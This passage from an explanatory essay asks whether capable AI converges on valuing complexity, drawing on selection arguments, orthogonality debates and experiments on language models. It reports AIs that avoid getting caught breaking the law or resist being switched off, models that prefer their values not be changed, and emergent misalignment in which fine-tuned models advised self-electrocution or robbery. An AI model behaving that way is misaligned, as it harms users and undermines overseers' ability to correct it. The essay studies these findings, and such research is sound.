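If an AI with either goal would have a 95 per cent chance of increasing its energy use, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Measuring functional information could distinguish the two goals, but someone would first have to choose which function to measure, which amounts to choosing the goal.

The trend is some evidence against modest goals. An AI that wanted only to prove one theorem and then switch itself off would need few resources, so an AI that keeps expanding probably has some other goal. That goal could still be any of a very wide range, from curing every disease to counting grains of sand.

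A paperclip maximizer might eventually melt down its own factories to make the last few paperclips. Complexity would then collapse, because a planet of identical paperclips would be hardly more complex than a crystal. The flourishing society, by contrast, would try to preserve itself. But this difference would appear only at the end, after the AI had spent perhaps billions of years collecting matter. The trend could rule out the paperclip goal in advance only if complexity never fell, and no known law guarantees that.

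The argument is also stronger for energy and matter than for complexity. Complexity often hinders an agent pursuing a goal, because a simpler machine is easier to build, test and repair. Even the pursuit of resources is conditional. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that an AI that gathers power as a means to its goals would stop if it found a better way to achieve them.

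### Selection

Hendrycks makes the strongest case that a general process will shape what AIs are like. His argument does not need a purpose in the universe or an AI that understands cosmology. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones, through inheritance or some other route.
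- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AIs could easily meet all three conditions. Developers build systems with different goals and abilities, and they reuse the code, data and training methods of earlier versions. Customers adopt some systems widely and abandon others.

A small difference in growth has a large effect over time. Suppose two companies run by AIs start with equal shares of an economy, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent. After 50 years, the faster company has grown by a factor of 1.10^50, or about 117, and the slower one by a factor of 1.05^50, or about 11.5. The faster company's share is then

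117 / (117 + 11.5) ≈ 91 per cent

After 100 years, the company that grew faster owns about 99 per cent of the economy, although neither AI has changed its goal.

The slower company is still more than eleven times its original size. If the two companies were competing for a fixed stock, the same change in shares would shrink the slower one from 50 per cent of that stock to 9 per cent. Selection therefore removes slow growers only when they compete for scarce resources.

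Hendrycks predicts that the winners will be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others. One of his examples is an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". It has more options than an AI that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better, and less scrupulous companies will prefer it. An AI that is hard to switch off is also likely to stay in use longer.

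This prediction is about behaviour. Hendrycks compares AIs with male lions, which kill cubs fathered by rivals. The mother can then mate again sooner, so the killer has more offspring, though he knows nothing about genes. AIs likewise can act as if they intend to spread without intending to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. An AI could do that while wanting only to be helpful.

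Many final goals can therefore produce the same successful behaviour. The AI that runs the faster-growing company might value growth for its own sake, want money to make paperclips or obey its shareholders. Selection for growth would favour all three equally until their behaviour diverged. An AI that planned to stop growing and spend its wealth would fall behind once it did, so selection would have some influence on goals in the long run.

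The traits that selection favours also depend on who does the selecting. Wild wheat scatters its ripe grain, but early farmers unknowingly favoured plants that held on to theirs, a trait that makes it hard for wheat to spread without people. If customers and regulators consistently reject deceptive AIs, honest ones could spread in the same way. Hendrycks doubts that people can reliably select for honesty, because they reward what they believe to be true, so an AI may learn to tell them what they expect to hear.

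He also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and played far better, but their reasoning is much harder to follow. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the newer programs have more selfish goals, since both kinds only try to win at chess.

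Selection is little help in predicting the goals of the first AI of a new kind. Its developers may have tried many versions, but they kept the ones that did best in their tests, not the ones that had spread furthest in the world. Selection also can't operate if a single AI has no rivals. Hendrycks thinks this is unlikely, because AIs are improving gradually, different users need different systems, and a varied group usually makes better decisions than one member alone. Several companies now sell capable systems, which supports his view. But he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument requires.

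Accurate copying could also weaken selection, because selection can change goals only if they vary. In an example on Arbital, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, since he can foresee the murders. A paperclip maximizer would have a similar reason to make sure its successors wanted paperclips. Hendrycks expects AIs to change quickly, perhaps with billions of generations in a human lifetime. If one copy in a million had a changed goal, about 99.9 per cent of lineages would still have the original goal after a thousand generations, but practically none would after a billion. Nobody knows the real error rate, or therefore how long an AI's original goal would last.

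*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI does not value survival or growth at the expense of others. It traces the values of organisms to their need to maintain themselves by taking in useful energy and getting rid of waste. Language models have no such need and learn values from texts and human feedback. This may fairly describe how AIs start out, but it doesn't rule out an AI that protects itself as a means to another goal. If selection gave organisms a drive to maintain themselves, it could also give one to AIs that competed for long enough.

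### Understanding and ethics

The argument from understanding could apply even to an AI with no rivals. In its best form, the argument is that the direction of the universe is a fact with practical importance, and that a more intelligent mind will discover more such facts and, if rational, adjust its aims to them.

In his essay for Centauri Dreams, Smart writes that the ethics and empathy of leading networks grow "apparently as a direct function of their complexity", and he expects machine life to be more ethical than biological life could ever be. As evidence, he cites historians and psychologists, including Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker, who describe a long decline in violence. He admits that little science exists today to prove or disprove his belief.

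A reader objected that a collapse could undo this progress, and that western civilization took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart replied that particular organizations fell and the wider network suffered much less. His claim is hard to refute if any setback can count as the failure of particular organizations.

People have also used complex networks for terrible ends. In the eighteenth century, the Atlantic slave trade connected banks, insurers, shipbuilders and plantations across four continents and carried millions of captives from Africa. People in the same network later campaigned to abolish the trade, and Smart could cite this as support for his view. But people in these networks depend on one another and can punish those who behave badly, which gives them reasons for restraint that a self-sufficient AI might lack.

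Even if Smart is right, he has not predicted that AIs will value complexity. A machine with great empathy might want people to live well without caring whether the universe becomes more complex.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky once held a similar view, though he later became one of the best-known critics of this kind of optimism. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls that in 1997 he expected any superintelligence to do what was right automatically, and to understand what was right better than people could. He ignored the possibility that life had no meaning, because in that case nothing anyone did would matter. By 2000 he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, and that nobody could therefore justify opposing it.

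Yudkowsky's doubts began when he considered that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work and would presumably rather stay alive whether or not life had meaning. To be fair to such people, Yudkowsky decided to design a fallback morality for an AI that found no meaning in the universe.

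That meant working out how to write a morality into a program without relying on a mysterious rightness that every intelligent mind would recognize. He says this technical work changed his mind over the following years, and that his reasons for starting it did not matter. He says his original mistake was to assume, without justification, that whatever is right must also be an argument that compels every possible mind.

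His story does not prove that his later view is correct, since people also change their minds for bad reasons. But the cosmic argument has the same gap he found. Someone who shows that the universe has a direction must still show that every mind that learns of it will want to follow it. Biologists understand natural selection but do not try to have as many children as possible, and doctors who study how a virus spreads use that knowledge to stop it.

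### Land's case against orthogonality

The British philosopher Nick Land, whose accelerationism predates e/acc, makes the more radical argument that intelligence supplies its own goal. *Of Machines and Monkeys* contrasts this with the traditional view that an ultimate purpose stands above intelligence and directs it.

Land thinks the only final goals that matter are the instrumental goals that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in 2008, such as survival, resources and self-improvement. The greatest of them, in his view, is the drive to become more intelligent. His main reasons are that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a useful means, and that an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will defeat one that serves an outside purpose. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent restatement of his view, adds that an agent's goals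 change in a particular direction as it becomes more intelligent.

Land is right that means can become ends. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and people now enjoy sweeteners that supply no energy. But the same process has produced a love of music, pets, gardens and chess, so it is better evidence that final goals will vary than that they will all converge on intelligence.

His claim about competition is doubtful for very capable agents. Suppose two equally intelligent AIs are rivals, and one wants intelligence for its own sake while the other wants paperclips. When stronger defences would be more useful than further study, the paperclip maximizer builds them while the other keeps studying. Arbital answers the related claim that a paperclip maximizer would fall behind because it lacks curiosity. It argues that anyone who says this has thought of a better plan for making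 paperclips, and a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would think of it too.

Land has a stronger case for agents with limited time and knowledge. Animals eat because they are hungry, which is quicker than calculating how each meal will affect their reproduction. Programmers sometimes give learning programs a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, because rewards for the real task can be too rare to learn from. A built-in drive to learn can therefore be useful, and it may remain when it no longer serves the original goal.

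Land also changes the story about Gandhi. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might alter his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing the pill puts fixed values above the ability to work out what to do. The example shows how an agent could lose its goal by accepting an improvement, but not what the new goal would be.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a position between Land and his opponents. In *Book review: Xenosystems*, she writes that his argument refutes less technical versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve existing human values. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she argues that intelligence and goals are neither fully independent nor bound to converge. An agent's values partly depend on its concepts and on how it thinks, so some of those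 values will change as it learns. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how they will change.

Land's prediction is about intelligence, and it could come true without any increase in complexity, because a more intelligent mind could be simpler than the one it replaced.

### Diamonds and corridors

Learning could also change an agent's goal by replacing the concepts that define it. This can happen in an ontological shift, a change in the agent's model of the world that requires restating its goal in new terms. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

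De Blanc tested one solution on a simple agent. The agent's model of the world is a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc's method is to search for translations between the new model and the old one, in both directions, that make their predictions about what the agent will see and where each move will take it match as closely as possible. A computer search, repeated ten times from random starting points, produced the translation in the table. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, which is to stand in the second location from the left.

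| New location | Old equivalent | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right-hand end does not change. The other goal becomes slightly blurred because the new middle location partly matches the old second one. Both restated goals stay close to the originals, and the method does not shift them toward complexity. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models, so it only illustrates how restatement could work.

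A more realistic case is an agent built to make diamonds. Suppose carbon is a basic substance in the agent's first model of the world, and its goal is to have as many carbon atoms as possible bonded to four other carbon atoms. It then learns that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. It can restate its goal by defining carbon as any atom with six protons, but it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and slowly decays into nitrogen.

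Different answers would lead to slightly different diamonds. None would give the agent a reason to prefer complexity, and diamond is a crystal, which scores low on every measure of complexity considered so far. If the agent learned cosmology, it might hurry to reach distant carbon before the expansion of the universe carried it out of reach, but it would still count the same things as diamonds.

Some changes in an agent's beliefs could be more disruptive. An agent whose goal was to please spirits could not restate that goal in terms of its new beliefs if it concluded that spirits do not exist. People who lose their religious faith face a similar problem and have turned to many different purposes, including serving cosmic evolution. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases. The replacement goal probably depends on the agent's other goals and habits of thought,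 so the history of the universe would not be enough to predict it.

### What is possible and what is probable

Armstrong gives the fullest defence of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. But Armstrong imagines a similar agent with some goal G that designs a practical machine to pursue G. If the agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though nobody could build the agent itself.

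Anyone who denies this has to accept that a rich and determined society could spend a million years trying to build an efficient machine with goal G and would be certain to fail. It would also be strange if all superintelligences ended up with the same few goals and their designers could not prevent this, even if they knew about it and tried. Armstrong also asks why design mistakes should narrow the range of goals instead of widening it.

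His most concrete argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A program of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips could describe several plans to the Oracle, ask how many paperclips each would produce and choose the best. Together, the two would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who holds that every superintelligence must value complexity would therefore have to deny that people could ever build an Oracle. A predictor this good might need goals of its own to decide what to investigate, and these could interfere with its answers, but that is no reason to expect it to value complexity.

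Some people who believe in objective moral truths object that a superintelligence able to master mathematics should also discover these truths and act on them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday, although he knows that both would hurt. Many people think this preference is irrational, and a better mind might give it up.

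But the man makes no mistake in prediction or planning, so getting better at them would not necessarily cure him. Scott Aaronson, who helped devise the coffee automaton, thinks it possible but far from obvious that an AI could master human moral philosophy without ever using it to question its goal of making paperclips. Even if such an AI did question its goal, the moral truths people usually propose concern happiness and suffering. The cosmic argument holds only if complexity is also good and every sufficiently intelligent mind would both discover this and care about it.

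Armstrong's argument is limited because showing that an agent is possible does not show that anyone is likely to build it. Arbital supposes that the design of a mind takes a million bits to describe. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible designs, and a single exception is enough to refute a claim about all of them. But counting possibilities does not give their probabilities. Nearly all of the about 3 × 10^141 strings of 100 letters are gibberish, yet most of the strings that people write make sense.

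The goals of real AIs could be similarly concentrated. Most developers want systems that people can live with, training on human writing might pass on human concerns, and an AI might need something like social feeling to understand people well. Commercial pressure could instead favour systems that seek growth. Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is mainly useful in practice as a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Finding out which goals are likely requires evidence about how people build and train AIs, including measurements of the preferences that existing models show.

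## What experiments on language models show about where goals come from

An attractor is a state toward which systems move from many different starting points. If valuing complexity were an attractor for intelligent minds, as the argument from understanding implies, AI models trained in different ways should come to value it as they grow more capable. A weaker version of this view predicts only that their preferences will grow more alike.

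Researchers can test both predictions on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples or rewards, usually to make it a helpful assistant.

### Preferences that grow more alike

The best evidence for convergence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and made them choose one from each pair. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and then looked for utilities, numbers expressing how much a model values each outcome, that would explain its choices. They gave each outcome x an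 average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

Utilities explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent. Models' utilities also became more similar to each other as their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose.

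The models' shared preferences had little to do with cosmic evolution. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models' preferences clustered on the political left. Larger models generally preferred not to gain power by coercion or have their values changed. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves spread. This last result, which the researchers call preliminary, fits Hendrycks's worry about selection better than the idea that models value complexity.

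None of the case studies in *Utility Engineering* tests for a preference for complexity, and none of its 20 sample outcomes mentions complexity. One sample outcome is the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, but a model could rank that outcome highly for many reasons. The study therefore supports the weaker prediction but doesn't test the stronger one.

### How stable the preferences are

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices proves little. A model that really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the original study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. The table gives the share of these comparisons in which a model never chose a better version less often than a worse one:

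| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was not the most coherent, which is evidence against the claim that coherence simply rises with capability. But the test is strict, since a dip from 50 to 48 per cent counts as a failure.

The trade-offs a model makes also depend on the setting in which it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices from five models. Some choices were made with no context, and others were made as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported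 that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A change of that size would make the number of American lives about four or twenty-five instead of ten.

Newer models do give consistent answers within a single setting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method on seven of them, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model's choices were therefore consistent with one another, though preferences could still differ between models. The paper also reports a gap between these stated preferences and the models' behaviour.

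Part of the convergence could also be statistical. Weaker models answer more erratically, and this noise lowers the measured agreement between models. If two models have identical preferences but noise accounts for half the variation in each one's measured utilities, those utilities will have a correlation of about 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9, even though neither model's preferences have changed.

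### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Other experiments keep a model's capability roughly constant and change its training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

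Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on good answers to the same kinds of question did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for its own wrong answers instead of training it on examples.

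Fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, and a confused model might give harmful answers by accident. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured capability and coherence separately from misconduct in eight models and thirteen sets of training data. For twelve of the sets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and the comparison models showed almost no misalignment. Models with similar overall rates of misconduct could differ greatly in the kinds they showed, such as deception, discrimination or flattery.

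According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The effect depended more on the apparent purpose of the answers than on the code itself.

These results suggest that what a model pursues depends on its training and not only on its capability, because versions of one model with similar abilities behaved very differently after training on a few thousand examples. Malicious answers do not prove that a model has a lasting malicious goal, but Mazeika and colleagues changed stated preferences directly by fine-tuning a small model on about 10,000 choices to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new choices rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

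Someone who believes in an attractor could reply that it affects only models more capable than present ones. No experiment on present models can rule this out, but if it is true, the convergence seen so far is not evidence for an attractor.

Researchers disagree about why training on a narrow task affects a model's behaviour so widely. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a related structure that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero.

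Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, partly predicted a model's behaviour after narrow fine-tuning from its activity beforehand. On either account, what a model learned earlier influences how new training changes it.

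Emergent misalignment can be fragile. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), which included ordinary chat data in the training, it was negligible in five of six models and had a rate of 18 per cent in the sixth. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 good examples. The model returned to the conduct of a helpful assistant, which its developers had already trained into it, so that earlier training may explain what looks like a return to an attractor. Quick recovery may also depend on superficial details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues first saw a model recover after about 40 good examples, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones.

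### Conversations between two copies of Claude

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety and behaviour, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state that appeared when its researchers connected copies of Claude and let them talk freely. The researcher who ran these experiments recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations moved from consciousness and philosophy to gratitude, and then to something like spiritual bliss. One copy wrote "All becomes One becomes All" in an exchange quoted by IFLScience.

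The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* reports that the model reached this state in about 100 per cent of open-ended conversations. In tests that assigned the model a task or role, including harmful ones, it did so within 50 turns only about 13 per cent of the time, according to a passage of the system card reproduced in *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*. The lower figure is evidence against a strong attractor, which should draw in conversations from many starting points.

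Later models tend to talk about other things. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes tests in which Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model:

| Model | Most common main topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |

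A change of topic between model generations fits changes in training better than the idea that capable minds all end up in the same place. But we cannot tell how a conversation ended from its main topic, so we cannot use these figures to check whether the blissful endings have disappeared.

Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that a slight bias in Claude's personality builds up as each copy responds to the other. If every reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, 30 replies would multiply the effusiveness by about 17. Their own nature is also an obvious subject for two AIs told to talk about anything, and human writing about consciousness contains plenty of mystical language. The transcripts are not enough to show whether Claude has real experiences, though some people take them as a sign that it does.

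Even if Claude really experienced something in these conversations, that would not make cosmic unity its goal. A goal affects what an agent chooses when it has to give something up, and Claude did not have to give up anything here. A model that turned down other rewards to reach this state, or made plans to return to it after an interruption, would be better evidence. Unity is also an odd sign of a desire for complexity, since a universe where everything had become one would have few differentiated parts.

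### Telling an attractor from shared data

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' preferences converge because developers pre-train them on overlapping data. A more capable model absorbs more of the opinions in the public text they share, much as students who use the same textbook agree more as they learn it better, even where it is wrong. The models in *Utility Engineering* were also all chat models, which developers fine-tune toward similar ideas of a good assistant. Shared training can therefore explain why agreement rises with capability, without an attractor.

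To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary data and capability independently. They could train two families of models, each in several sizes, on texts that teach the same facts but different values. One collection would praise growing complexity, and the other would praise simplicity and stillness. The researchers would skip the usual assistant training and compare preferences within and between the families:

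| Explanation | Models trained on the same texts | Models trained on different texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Grow more alike with capability | Stay apart |
| Attractor | Grow more alike with capability | Also grow more alike with capability |

Complexity would be the attractor only if the larger models taught to value simplicity came to value complexity instead. Asking the same questions repeatedly would show how much of any convergence came from less noise in the answers. The outcomes offered to the models would also need to separate final goals from instrumental ones. For example, a model could choose between an intricate lifeless galaxy and a uniform one, neither of which anyone would ever see or use. The researchers would have to specify which measure of complexity they meant.

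In a cheaper version, researchers could fine-tune existing models of several sizes toward opposite values, continue training them on neutral text and see whether the larger ones converged on the same values. But these models already share much of their pre-training, which could still explain any convergence.

The full experiment has a similar weakness, because people wrote both collections of text. If the two families both produced the judgment that pain is bad, the reason might be that people have similar bodies and needs. Agents that learned entirely in simulated worlds would avoid this problem, but the most capable general-purpose models still learn from human writing.
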